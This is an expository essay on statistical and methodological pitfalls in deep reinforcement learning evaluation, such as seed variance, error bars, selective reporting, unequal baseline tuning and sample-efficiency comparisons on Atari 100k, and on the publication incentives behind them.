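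The curves are a good warning, but the p-value isn't reliable. Henderson and colleagues averaged the test over all of training, but points along a learning curve aren't independent, since a run that is ahead after 1 million steps will usually still be ahead after 1.1 million. Comparing ten runs at hundreds of points therefore doesn't give hundreds of independent measurements. The reported t of −9.09 also doesn't match the p-value, because an ordinary test with five scores per group would give p of about 0.00002.

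The way the runs are divided also matters, because ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways. If the scores were 1 through 10, comparing the five worst with the five best would give a p-value of about 0.001, even though all ten runs came from the same program. A p-value is only meaningful if the researcher forms the groups without looking at the scores.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, ran a cleaner version of the experiment, with one score per run. They compared two groups of runs of the same DDPG program on HalfCheetah, using five seeds per group. Each run's score was its average return over the last 100 evaluation episodes. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to vary by different amounts, gave p = 0.031 for the difference between them.

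To measure how often this happens, Colas and colleagues repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 DDPG runs. With five runs per group, Welch's test gave a false positive slightly more than 5% of the time, close to the rate it is designed to allow. Two sets of runs from the same program can therefore look significantly different, but with a valid test this happens much less often than the TRPO example might suggest.

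The seed alone can cause this variation. In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) built a simulator that removes other sources of randomness and used PPO to teach a simulated drone to hover. Five runs with the same seed produced identical networks at every checkpoint and a final return of 18.43. Five runs with different seeds averaged 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27. Fixing the seed makes a result repeatable but doesn't show how the algorithm would perform with another seed. Agarwal and colleagues say that a fixed set of seeds may favour some algorithms over others.

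### What error bars leave out

Error bars can show either the standard deviation, which measures the spread between runs, or the standard error, which measures the uncertainty about their average. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. If scores have a standard deviation of 100, the standard error is about 45 with 5 runs and 10 with 100 runs, even though individual runs are equally unpredictable in both cases.

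A reader comparing two algorithms needs to know the uncertainty in their average performance, or the spread of results across training runs if the plan is to train one agent and put it in a robot.

*Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Tanaka and Mahmood, reports results from training PPO and SAC 100 times each per task on 59 simulated robot tasks. For about 68% of the algorithm and task pairs, the scores departed significantly from a normal distribution. Many of these may still be close to normal, because a test with 100 runs can detect fairly mild departures. But on the pendulum-swingup task, about 30% of the PPO runs failed, and a band of one standard deviation around the mean didn't include them.

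For example, suppose 70 of 100 runs score 800 and the other 30 score 0. The mean is 560 and the standard deviation is about 367, so a band of one standard deviation either side of the mean runs from 193 to 927. A band of one standard error runs from 523 to 597. Neither band includes the failed runs, and no run scored near 560.

Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile scores as a share of the possible range of scores. On 21 tasks where every algorithm they compared made some progress, this gap averaged 29% for PPO, 20% for SAC, and 12% for TD-MPC, which plans with a learned model of its environment. In their supervised learning experiments, the gap was never more than 5%.

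They also found that normalizing the signals inside the networks tended to narrow the gap for PPO, but not for SAC. A trick can therefore help by making training more reliable, a benefit researchers may miss if they compare only averages.

Rare failures are especially easy to miss. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) trained DQN on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task, and about 5% of runs went very badly. A set of ten runs will include no such failure about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). When that happens, the researcher will overestimate the average and underestimate the spread, and most of the usual confidence intervals will be misleading. In this case, about 30 runs were enough to estimate the average accurately.

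### Statistics for a handful of runs

Agarwal and colleagues proposed several tools for benchmarks that have many tasks but few runs per task. Suppose an algorithm has these human-normalized scores, where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance:

| Game | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| D | 0.9 | 12 |

The mean is 2.0, higher than seven of the eight scores, because one run on game D scored very high. Researchers often report the median of the games' averages instead, which here is 0.7. That median depends only on games B and C, so it would still be 0.7 if the algorithm scored zero on game A.

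The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of all the runs and averages the rest. Here the remaining scores are 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so the interquartile mean is 0.6. It excludes the extreme score of 12 but uses more of the data than the median does.

A bootstrap interval estimates how much this number might change if someone repeated the experiment. For each game, the computer draws two runs at random from the original two, with replacement, so game D's 12 might appear twice or not at all. It then calculates the interquartile mean of all the drawn runs. It repeats this process thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Statisticians call this a stratified bootstrap because the computer draws separately within each game.

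A performance profile shows the whole distribution of scores. For any score τ, it gives

F(τ) = number of runs scoring above τ / total number of runs,

assuming every game has the same number of runs. In the example, F(0.4) is 5/8 and F(1) is 2/8. If one algorithm's curve is higher everywhere, it is better at every level of performance. If the curves cross, one algorithm might have more runs above human level while the other has fewer very poor ones.

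Agarwal and colleagues also calculated the probability that a new algorithm would beat an older one on a randomly chosen task. On Procgen, a set of 16 games with computer-generated levels, it was only 50–70% for several published improvements. In one case it was 40–50%, although the newer algorithm's inventors had claimed an improvement. A probability of 60% can still reflect a real gain, but a much weaker one than "outperforms" suggests. The same tools also weakened several claims about Atari.

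The interquartile mean is less suitable for a single task. In the earlier example with 30 failures in 100 runs, it would drop 25 of the failures and 25 of the successes, raising the reported score from 560 to 720. Patterson and colleagues found occasional disastrous DQN runs in nearly every environment they tested, including Lunar Lander agents that flew away. They recommend the interquartile mean mainly for collections of tasks, where a few trivial or impossible ones would otherwise distort the average.

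A bootstrap needs fewer runs per task when it pools scores from many tasks. For a single task, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, advise against using it with fewer than 50 runs. Agarwal and colleagues pooled scores from 26 Atari games and found that it worked well with 10 runs per game, or 260 scores in total, though the intervals were too narrow with 3 runs per game. By the single-task standard, the bootstrap intervals that Henderson and colleagues calculated from five runs on single tasks were probably too narrow.

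Researchers also disagree about p-values. Colas and colleagues consider significance tests a necessary first step, whereas Agarwal and colleagues advise against them. Readers often take a non-significant result as proof that two algorithms perform equally well, and with enough runs even a trivial difference becomes significant. A confidence interval for the difference avoids much of this problem because it shows the range of plausible gains.

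### How many seeds are enough?

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the gain compared with the noise. A standard approximation for each algorithm is

n ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/Δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/Δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference between the averages. With this many runs, a test at the usual 0.05 threshold detects the difference 80% of the time. If the difference equals one standard deviation, each algorithm needs about 16 runs. If it is half as large, each needs about 63.

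*What Broke & Why* (2026) applies this calculation to language models trained by reinforcement learning, with a standard deviation between seeds of about 5 percentage points. A 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per version to detect, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes about 99.

Too few seeds can also hide a real improvement. Colas and colleagues ran SAC and TD3 on HalfCheetah 192 times each and found that SAC's average score was 0.93 standard deviations higher. If the scores were normally distributed, a t-test with five seeds per algorithm would detect a difference of this size only about a quarter of the time.

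In 2018, Colas and colleagues compared two ways of adding random exploration to DDPG. With five seeds each, the averages were 3,523 and 4,905, but Welch's test gave p = 0.1. They calculated that a test of this size had a 51% chance of missing such a difference, and that ten seeds would reduce the risk to 19%. With ten seeds, p was 0.0037. They chose ten based on this calculation rather than adding seeds until p fell below 0.05, which would produce many more false alarms.

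These calculations need an estimate of σ, which is unreliable when it comes from only a few runs. In one example from Colas and colleagues, a pilot study of five runs could underestimate σ by 40% and lead a researcher to use 7 seeds when the comparison needed 17. They recommend at least 20 runs for the pilot study, which is more than most papers use for the final result.

### The best of twenty

Random variation becomes a larger problem when researchers can choose which result to report. Suppose two methods are equally good, and their scores follow the same normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100 points. A researcher trains the baseline once, tries the new method with 20 settings that make no difference, and reports the best score. The highest of 20 draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the new method appears to beat the baseline by about 187 points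 on average.

The new method will also win about 95% of the time. All 21 runs are equally likely to have the highest score, and 20 of them belong to the new method. The apparent gain grows with the number of trials:

| Trials of the new method | Average apparent gain over one baseline run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 56 |
| 5 | 116 |
| 10 | 154 |
| 20 | 187 |
| 100 | 251 |

Patterson and colleagues call this maximization bias. Averaging five seeds for each of the 20 settings would reduce the bias from 187 points to about 84, because averages vary less than single runs. Retraining the winning setting on new seeds and reporting only the new scores would eliminate it.

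Patterson and colleagues consider this two-stage procedure a reasonable place to start, but the search may pick the wrong setting by chance, and many new runs will then give a precise estimate for an inferior setting. They propose repeatedly resampling the runs for every setting and recording the highest average each time. This shows how much the tuned score depends on luck, but the recorded maxima will still tend to be too high.

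Choosing among runs has the same effect as choosing among settings, and Colas and colleagues write that the random seed "is not an hyperparameter." Henderson and colleagues found papers that reported only the top few of several runs. In the example above, reporting the best five of ten runs would add about 74 points.

Some researchers instead report the highest score an agent reached at any point in training. This can favor an agent whose performance fluctuates a lot, even if it ends up no better than a steadier one. Agarwal and colleagues found that such scores are generally not comparable with scores from the end of training.

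### When one method gets more tuning

Rerunning the chosen settings with new random seeds removes the luck from a search, but not the benefit of extra tuning. Settings usually affect performance, so a method that has had 20 attempts at finding good ones has a real advantage over a method that has had one. The scores may therefore be perfectly repeatable and still be weak evidence of which method is better.

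To show how unequal tuning can mislead, Patterson and colleagues presented a simple Q-learning agent as a new algorithm, "DeepQ", and tested it on Lunar Lander. It easily beat a freely available DQN implementation whose default settings came from another environment. DQN performed much better once they tuned it for Lunar Lander. A researcher who stopped after the first comparison could have published a spurious improvement.

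They recommend testing at least the same number of settings for each method. But equal numbers don't guarantee an equally thorough search. With six settings, a researcher can try six values of one hyperparameter, or only three values of one combined with two of another. Newer algorithms often have more hyperparameters to tune. Adkins and colleagues count 16 in DQN, 25 in Rainbow (which adds several improvements to DQN), and 34 in Agent57 (a later Atari system).

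The amount of tuning can also change which method wins. In their PPO experiments, Adkins and colleagues measured how many of four hyperparameters they had to tune separately for each task to reach 95% of the fully tuned score. Some versions stopped improving after three, while others kept improving through the fourth. The ranking of plain PPO and a version with one of the DreamerV3 tricks depended on how many hyperparameters were tuned, so a claim that the trick helps is incomplete without that number.

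*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a much larger scale for offline learning, in which an agent learns only from recorded data. The team trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets. On 49 of the datasets, they also ran the original programs with their authors' recommended settings, or the closest available ones. The study's tuned versions did substantially better than these, and Implicit Q-Learning (IQL) overtook Batch-Constrained Q-learning (BCQ).

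Unequal tuning probably doesn't explain the new order, because IQL and BCQ each had about 200 training runs per robot-control or navigation dataset. Behaviour cloning, which only imitates the recorded actions, was also much more competitive than its usual place near the bottom of published rankings suggests. Even after tuning, no algorithm was best on every dataset, and the rankings changed depending on which datasets were included.

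The study shows how unreliable a comparison can be when a researcher takes a baseline's settings from another task. It doesn't show that the original papers were wrong, because their settings were not always designed for these datasets. The experiments took nearly one million GPU hours, far more than most research groups could use to check a baseline.

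## How do unreported tricks distort comparisons of sample efficiency?

Sample efficiency describes how much interaction with the environment an algorithm needs to reach a given score. It matters because experience can be hard to collect, as with a real robot, which can't fall over a million times the way a simulated one can. A comparison of sample efficiency depends on both the score and the amount of experience, and unreported choices can distort both.

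Some researchers fix the amount of experience and compare scores, while others fix the score and compare the experience needed. These methods can rank the same algorithms differently. Suppose algorithm A reaches 100 points after 50,000 steps and then stops improving, while B needs 80,000 steps for 100 points but reaches 300 after 200,000. A is more efficient if the goal is 100 points, but B is better if 200,000 steps are available. A third method, which *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses, averages the return over every episode in the run, so learning early raises an algorithm's score.

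### What counts as experience

Atari researchers count experience in agent steps or game frames, and with the usual frame skip of 4, one step is four frames. The Atari 100k benchmark allows 100,000 steps on each of 26 games, which is 400,000 frames, or just under two hours of play, per game. The older standard of 200 million frames is 500 times as much. The units are easy to confuse. Castro describes 200 million frames as around 38 hours of play, but at 60 frames per second it is about 38 days.

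Parallel copies of the environment can also make step counts inconsistent, because some libraries count the steps of every copy and others don't. Tanaka and Mahmood avoided parallel copies in their PPO and SAC experiments to stay closer to real-world conditions.

The number of updates per step is easier to overlook because it doesn't affect the count of experience. DQN stores its experience in a replay buffer and, by default, learns from a random batch of 32 stored steps after every fourth new step, so it uses each step about 8 times on average. With one update per step, it would use each step about 32 times, and with eight updates per step, about 256 times. The agent then learns more from the same experience but uses more computation.

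Kielak (2020), in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, uses r for the number of updates per step. DQN's default is r = 1/4, or one update every four steps. A higher r is fine in itself, but if a new method has a much higher r than its baseline, the comparison measures the effect of the extra updates along with that of the new idea.

### SimPLe's lead over Rainbow

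The Atari 100k benchmark comes from Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*. Their agent, SimPLe, learns to imitate the game and then practises in the imitation:

1. The agent plays the real game for 6,400 steps, at first with random actions.
2. A network learns to predict the next frame and the reward from the last four frames and the chosen action.
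3. PPO trains the policy inside this predicted game, usually for 800,000 simulated steps.
4. The improved policy plays the real game for another 6,400 steps, and the cycle repeats.

After 15 cycles, SimPLe has taken 102,400 real steps and 15.2 million simulated ones. Only the real steps count towards its sample efficiency.

The main baseline was Rainbow, which combines improvements to DQN. Kaiser and colleagues reported that Rainbow needed at least twice as much experience to match SimPLe on more than half of the games, and more than ten times as much on Freeway.

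The Freeway figure is less reliable than it appears. SimPLe averaged 16.7 points, while Rainbow averaged 12.6 after 500,000 steps and 13.0 after a million. Because Rainbow's learning curve was nearly flat, a small change in SimPLe's score would greatly change the number of steps Rainbow needed to match it. SimPLe's five runs had a standard deviation of 15.7 points. If its average had been 12, which is well within the noise, the advantage would have been less than fivefold.

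The choice of games also depended on results. The paper gives scores for 36 games, but the benchmark keeps only the 26 on which SimPLe or Rainbow did better than random play after 100,000 steps. The benchmark would not count a future method's success on the other ten. Castro found that even the ranking of DQN and Rainbow depends on which games a researcher includes.

### The cost of tuning the baseline

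Kaiser and colleagues called their Rainbow baseline "highly tuned". Their appendix lists the values they considered for five hyperparameters, with 2, 3, 2, 4 and 2 options respectively. This gives

2 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 96 combinations.

In the paper's hyperparameter search, five agents were trained on Pong for a million steps with each combination tried. Trying all 96 combinations would have taken 96 × 5 × 1,000,000 = 480 million steps, about 37 times the 13 million needed to evaluate Rainbow at 100,000 steps with five runs on each of the 26 games. The paper doesn't state whether all 96 were tried, but even three would have taken 15 million steps, more than the evaluation.

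A label such as "100,000 steps" doesn't include the search for good settings, and whether it should depends on the use. Someone who applies the finished settings to a new game doesn't have to repeat the search. But if someone has to tune the algorithm on a physical robot, the search is part of their work, and an algorithm that needs a month of tuning before it can learn in two hours is not very efficient for them.

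For all its cost, the search had the wrong target. It selected settings that did well on Pong after a million steps, but the comparison with SimPLe took place after 100,000 steps on 26 games. The chosen Rainbow waited 20,000 steps before it began to learn, which was a fifth of its budget, and then updated its network only once every four steps. (The appendix also gives 8,000 as the best interval for refreshing the target network, although this isn't one of the four values it lists.)

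### Rainbow with other settings

A few months after SimPLe appeared, van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) explained in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* why its lead was surprising. A replay buffer is itself a kind of model, because the agent can use it to look up exactly what happened after a given action in a given state. A learned model that starts from the same states can at best reproduce those outcomes, and it will often get them wrong. A learned model has advantages when the agent uses it to plan ahead from its current state, but if it only supplies training data, replaying real experience should work at least as well.

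They tested this with a version of Rainbow now known as data-efficient Rainbow, or DER. It updated its network after every step and started learning after 1,600 steps instead of 20,000. It also used longer multi-step returns, meaning that its learning target added up real rewards over 20 steps instead of 3 before relying on the network's own prediction.

DER matched SimPLe after 70,000 steps, and by 100,000 steps its median score was roughly 25% higher. Van Hasselt and colleagues reported that DER did better on 17 of the 26 games, although their table shows 16. They used the SimPLe scores from the first version of the SimPLe paper. Kaiser and colleagues later improved SimPLe, partly by training its game model five times longer, and with the improved scores each agent does better on 13 games.

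The DER paper also has a small reporting problem. The main text describes the earlier start and the longer returns as "the only other changes" besides the more frequent updates, and then mentions the choice of network. The appendix adds that the network is smaller than the original Rainbow's and that the learning rate is 0.0001 instead of 0.0000625. A reader who rebuilt DER from the main text would probably miss the learning rate.

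Kielak took a simpler approach and raised the number of updates to eight per step, naming the result Overtrained Rainbow (OTRainbow). He also shortened random exploration and refreshed the target network more often, to suit the shorter training. OTRainbow also outscored the improved SimPLe in 13 games.

The table compares the three versions of Rainbow. The medians come from the published scores for each game, normalized using the human and random-play scores in the DER paper. On the same scale, the improved SimPLe has a median of 13.4%.

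| | SimPLe's baseline | DER | OTRainbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps before learning starts | 20,000 | 1,600 | 20,000 |
| Updates per step after that | 1/4 | 1 | 8 |
| Total updates in 100,000 steps | 20,000 | 98,400 | 640,000 |
| Length of multi-step return | 3 | 20 | 3 |
| Median human-normalized score | 3.1% | 16.1% | 20.4% |

All three are Rainbow with 100,000 steps of experience, but the best median is more than six times the worst. A paper that described its method only as "Rainbow at 100,000 steps" could accurately report any of these results.

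Normalized scores also depend on which human scores are used. Kielak gives SimPLe a median of 10.2% instead of 13.4% because his human scores come from a different source. In Boxing, his human player scores 4.3 points, while the one in the DER paper scores 12.1. SimPLe's 7.8 points are therefore 188% of human performance with Kielak's human scores and 64% with the DER paper's. A new agent's normalized median is comparable with a published one only if both use the same reference scores.

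### Did the extra updates make the difference?

Kielak concluded that SimPLe's improvement came from extra updates, not from its model of the game. SimPLe's simulated steps give the policy far more training. By his calculation, an agent that used DQN inside SimPLe's predicted game would have r = 31.5, 126 times the default.

The experiments show only that Rainbow can do as well as SimPLe without a model of the game, so the original comparison was not good evidence for having one. Showing that SimPLe's own gains came from extra updates would require testing it with fewer updates. The agents also have different strengths. SimPLe scored 62,584 in Crazy Climber, compared with 21,328 for OTRainbow, but only 51 in Kangaroo, compared with 605. If SimPLe's advantage were only that it does more updates, the two agents should have more similar patterns of scores across games.

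Van Hasselt and colleagues ran ablations that better isolate the effect of update frequency. When they returned DER to one update every four steps, its performance dropped more than when they shortened the multi-step returns. Making the batches four times as large on this slower schedule, so that the agent replayed the same amount of data, still did significantly worse than updating after every step. The number of updates evidently matters, not only how often the agent revisits each memory.

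Kielak also looked at Episodic Backward Update (EBU), a variant of DQN that replays whole episodes from end to start. Its inventors had compared it with standard DQN, which makes fewer updates. After 10 million frames, EBU beat standard DQN on 20 of 25 games, but it beat a version of DQN with one update per step on only 14. More updates don't always help, though. The version with more updates did worse than standard DQN on 9 of the 25 games, and in Krull it scored 8,775 to standard DQN's 24,109. A fair baseline therefore needs a tuned update ratio, which may differ from the new method's.

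OTRainbow's advantage over SimPLe is clearer in computation than in scores. According to Kielak, the full version of SimPLe takes more than three weeks to train on 100,000 steps, while OTRainbow finishes within a day on eight processor cores.

### Rerunning the next generation

Researchers soon proposed more methods for Atari 100k, and most compared their scores with published results for DER or OTRainbow. Copying scores can also introduce errors. *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (2020), which introduced DrQ, lists SimPLe among its baselines. For at least ten of the 26 games, it gives the higher of SimPLe's original and improved results, and no single version of SimPLe achieved this set of scores. The mistake made the baseline look better, but a similar one could just as easily favour a new method.

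Agarwal and colleagues reran DER, OTRainbow and three newer agents (DrQ, CURL and SPR) 100 times each per game. DrQ randomly shifts the images slightly so that the network doesn't depend on exact positions. CURL also trains the network to recognize altered copies of the same image, and SPR trains it to predict its own future internal representations.

The reruns suggested that DER may be better than OTRainbow, although the published scores ranked OTRainbow higher. The reruns were not exact reproductions, because neither implementation was publicly available for the benchmark. Agarwal and colleagues reimplemented both in the Dopamine library and gave DER 10-step returns instead of 20-step ones.

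The comparison between CURL and DER changed most. CURL's published score for each run was the highest of ten evaluations during training, while DER's was the score at the end. DER scored far higher than CURL when Agarwal and colleagues used CURL's method for both, and clearly higher when they used end-of-training scores for both. CURL's reported gain in sample efficiency was therefore due to the difference in scoring.

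SUNRISE, another method tested on the benchmark, had a similar advantage. Its inventors tried eight sets of hyperparameters with three runs each and reported the best set for each game. To measure the effect of this selection, Agarwal and colleagues gave DER a hyperparameter that did nothing and picked the best of eight "settings" in the same way. Picking the best settings this way explained much of SUNRISE's lead over DER.

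DrQ's code also had the agent choose a random action 5% of the time during evaluation, instead of the standard 0.1%. Agarwal and colleagues therefore tested DrQ with both rates.

Some of the newer methods' gains were real, but the published numbers gave a poor idea of which methods worked and by how much. SPR's lead over DER was not statistically significant with 5 to 15 runs per game, but it was with more runs. With five runs, the standard version of DrQ had an estimated median score between 0.01 and 0.21 higher than DER's, where 1 is human performance.

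The same thing happened in robot control, where Agarwal and colleagues compared nine algorithms on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, using 100,000 or 500,000 steps of experience. Eight of the algorithms had been published with claims that they beat at least one of the others. Once the comparison accounted for variation between runs, most did not consistently rank above the algorithms they had reportedly beaten.

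### A different optimizer for DQN

Newer methods can also look more efficient because the baseline uses older components. The original DQN used the RMSProp optimizer, while most later agents use Adam. DQN also used the Huber loss, which equals half the squared error for small errors but limits the influence of large ones. With the usual threshold of 1, an error of 10 gives a Huber loss of 9.5, while half the squared error is 50.

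In *Revisiting Rainbow* (2020), Obando-Ceron and Castro compared RMSProp and Adam, each with the Huber loss and the squared error, on 60 Atari games. Adam with the squared error did overwhelmingly better than RMSProp with the Huber loss, DQN's original combination. With RMSProp, however, the Huber loss tended to do better than the squared error, so a researcher who changed only DQN's loss would have concluded that the original choice was right. On some smaller tasks, DQN with Adam and the squared error surpassed the full Rainbow agent.

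The choice of optimizer can affect how much credit later algorithms get. C51, which predicts the whole distribution of possible returns instead of the average, is reputed to be substantially better than DQN. When Agarwal and colleagues compared C51 with a version of DQN that used Adam, the ranges of plausible scores overlapped considerably. C51 may still be better, but an unknown part of its reported advantage over the original DQN may be due to the optimizer.

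Changes to an existing algorithm can greatly affect its sample efficiency. In *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow*, Schmidt and Schmied (2021) modified Rainbow and came close to its classic median score with one-twentieth of the data, training for 7.5 hours on one GPU. A new method that needs a fifth of the experience classic Rainbow does may therefore still need four times as much as a well-adjusted Rainbow.

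### When the training stops

The best settings, and even the best algorithm, can depend on how long training lasts. Castro lists Atari experiments of 400,000, 4 million, 40 million, 100 million and 200 million frames, and suspects that the available computing power usually decides the length. He cites a 2024 study by Ceron and others that found algorithm rankings to be highly sensitive to training length. For example, SimPLe's advantage over PPO was large at 100,000 steps but had disappeared by 500,000.

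Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, argues that researchers working with little data have chosen the wrong baselines because they assumed that the best algorithm at 200 million frames would also be the strongest competitor at 400,000. They therefore compared their methods with Rainbow and its relatives, which learn a whole distribution of returns. Learning this extra detail may take more data.

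Korkmaz supports the argument with a result about simpler learners, which predict returns as a weighted sum of d features. Regret is the total reward that a learner misses out on, compared with the best policy, over K episodes. In the hardest tasks, and leaving out constants and minor factors, it grows like

regret ≈ d√K + √d × I × K,

where I measures the error that remains however much data the learner has. The first term is the cost of learning the weights, and the second is the cost of having too simple a model. Take a small model with d = 4 and I = 0.05, and a large one with d = 25 and I = 0.002:

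| Episodes | Regret of the small model | Regret of the large model |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 400 + 1,000 = 1,400 | 2,500 + 100 = 2,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 4,000 + 100,000 = 104,000 | 25,000 + 10,000 = 35,000 |

The large model starts out worse than the small one but later overtakes it, and the ranking at either stage doesn't predict the ranking at the other. The theorem doesn't cover deep networks, so it makes a reversal on Atari plausible but doesn't explain any particular one.

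Korkmaz then trained seven older algorithms on Atari 100k. The table gives human-normalized scores for five of them. The dueling network, from 2016, is a version of DQN that estimates a state's value separately from each action's advantage. IQN, like C51, learns a distribution of returns.

| Algorithm | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.048 | 0.154 |
| Double DQN | 0.092 | 0.317 |
| Dueling network | 0.230 | 0.292 |
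| C51 | 0.094 | 0.311 |
| IQN | 0.053 | 0.205 |

The dueling network's median score is more than twice that of any of the others, but its mean score is slightly below those of C51 and Double DQN. Korkmaz emphasizes the median, which is the usual summary on this benchmark, but the case for the dueling network is weaker than the median alone suggests.

Tuning may also explain some of the dueling network's lead. Korkmaz gave all the algorithms the hyperparameters from the DrQ paper, which probably suited the dueling network best because DrQ is built on one. Like C51, DER learns a distribution of returns. The median of its published scores, with settings chosen for short training, is 0.161, compared with 0.094 for C51 in Korkmaz's comparison. This suggests that C51 could do better with more suitable settings.

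### Do newer gains survive a matched baseline?

DrQ is the clearest test because it adds only image augmentation to an existing algorithm. According to Korkmaz, the DrQ paper reported an 82% improvement over DER. The improvement shrinks to 11% when the baseline is the dueling network with DrQ's own settings. The dueling network is 15% ahead when compared with the lower DrQ scores from the reruns by Agarwal and colleagues.

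If these numbers are taken at face value, augmentation contributed little or nothing on Atari, and the settings accounted for most of the improvement. But Korkmaz also says that the DrQ paper never compared its method with the underlying algorithm, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's own table. *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* gives scores for an "efficient DQN" with and without DrQ. Adding DrQ raised the score from 558 to 771 in Alien and from 4,761 to 12,954 in Battle Zone, but lowered it from 590 to 452 in Assault.

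The two papers' results therefore seem to conflict on how well the agent performs without augmentation. Korkmaz wrote the baseline with different software libraries, so the conflict could come from small differences in code, like those found between other supposedly identical agents. Running the agent with and without augmentation in both programs would show whether it does.

A newer version of a method isn't necessarily more sample-efficient. Tanaka and Mahmood compared PPO, SAC, TD-MPC and its successor TD-MPC2 on the DeepMind Control Suite, and TD-MPC was the most sample-efficient. Their measure, the average return over the whole run, favours methods that learn quickly, so TD-MPC2 could still be the better choice for someone who cares only about the final policy.

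## Why do the tricks go unreported?

A common explanation is that the publication system rewards researchers for leaving out implementation tricks. Lipton and Steinhardt gave an early version of it in their 2018 position paper, *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, complaining that researchers often credit a new idea for gains that came from something else, such as better tuning. Under the heading "speculation", they suggested several causes, including complacency after rapid progress, a shortage of experienced reviewers in a growing field, and rewards for short-term success. In another position paper that year, *Winner's Curse?*, Sculley and colleagues warned that rigour might not have kept pace with results, and they also discussed incentives.

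Researchers can leave a trick out of a paper's text, which makes the method hard to reimplement. They can also leave it out of the baseline, which makes the new method look better than it is. These omissions can occur separately and may have different explanations.

### Novelty and record scores

According to Lipton and Steinhardt, peer review in machine learning places a premium on technical novelty, and authors may emphasize complicated models to satisfy it. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation is not a novel idea, so an author who traces a gain to that step has less novelty to claim. If reviewers also want high scores, the author still has a reason to use the trick. Both pressures are needed to produce the problem, because researchers who cared only about scores could freely report every trick, and those who cared only about novelty would not need the tricks.

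There is good evidence that reinforcement learning papers concentrate on scores. *Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Jordan, White and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 144 non-theoretical papers from NeurIPS 2022, one of the field's main conferences. Of these, 131 (91%) compared performance on benchmarks, while 51 (35%) included an experiment designed to find out how an algorithm works. Castro argues that famous game-playing results led researchers to put performance first, and that this implicitly devalues work that improves understanding without raising scores.

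The survey covers only accepted papers, though, so we can't tell from it whether reviewers prefer benchmark papers or researchers rarely write any other kind. Hicsonmez and colleagues advise reviewers not to reject a paper mainly because it lacks state-of-the-art results. This advice suggests they think it happens, but doesn't show that it does.

Studies of peer review give mixed evidence that reviewers favour novelty. Reviewers at ICLR, another main conference, score qualities such as soundness and contribution separately. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) reports that a paper's overall rating correlates most strongly with its contribution score, and next with soundness. That fits a preference for novelty, although a careful comparison of old methods can also be a contribution. Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, analysed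 more than 28,000 ICLR submissions and found that acceptance correlated with prompt, substantial replies to reviewers, clear writing and early submission. Good papers are probably easier to defend, so these correlations don't show that novelty is unimportant, but they weaken the case that it is the deciding factor.

Some reviewers push for disclosure. *AblationBench* (2025) searched about 89,100 ICLR reviews for mentions of ablations and collected 350 submissions whose reviewers had proposed a specific missing ablation. In 41 of 50 papers checked, the authors had accepted the suggestion and added the experiment in their reply or a later version. This suggests that reviewers want more than a novel method and a high score. But reviewers can only ask about components they know of. Someone who had read the PPO paper but not the code would have had no reason to request an ablation of value clipping.

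Another reason reviewers' demands don't easily explain what the PPO paper left out is that OpenAI released it as a preprint, not as a conference paper. Researchers may still write with reviewers in mind out of habit.

### Clean ideas and page limits

A short equation is easier to read and remember than an equation followed by nine adjustments. Lipton recalls an experienced colleague telling him, early in his doctorate, that his paper needed more equations. The colleague was describing how reviewing works, not endorsing the practice. This is one person's recollection, but many researchers have presumably received similar advice. Reporting a routine step like clipping observations does little to make a paper seem deep.

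Yet researchers have also done well by publishing lists of fixes. Rainbow is openly a combination of existing improvements to DQN, and the DreamerV3 paper describes its tricks. Lipton and Steinhardt even complain that some authors propose many changes without ablations, which can make it look as though they did more work. Perhaps researchers report fixes that look like ideas, such as symlog, which has a name and a formula, and leave out those that don't, such as a changed constant inside an optimizer.

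Page limits are a weaker explanation. They can force a detail out of the main text, as Hicsonmez and colleagues note, but authors can usually put it in an appendix. *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?* (2023), a study of ICLR 2022, found that longer papers were more likely to be accepted, with page counts that typically included appendices. Length itself may not help, since researchers with more results write longer papers, but there is no sign that reviewers punish it. Most implementation tricks also need very little space, and a nine-row table would have covered all of PPO's additions.

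### Working harder on one's own method

One possible reason baselines lack tricks is that researchers put less effort into them than into the new method. A week spent improving the new method may produce a publishable result, which a stronger baseline would make harder to get.

The pattern is older than deep reinforcement learning. Lipton and Steinhardt cite a 2009 study of information retrieval, the field behind search engines, which found that researchers kept comparing their methods with the same weak baselines, so a long series of reported improvements produced little overall progress. They also describe work by Melis and colleagues on LSTMs, a neural network design from 1997. Melis and colleagues found that better tuning produced the gains that a series of papers had credited to more complex designs, and that the original LSTM performed best when the designs were compared on equal terms.

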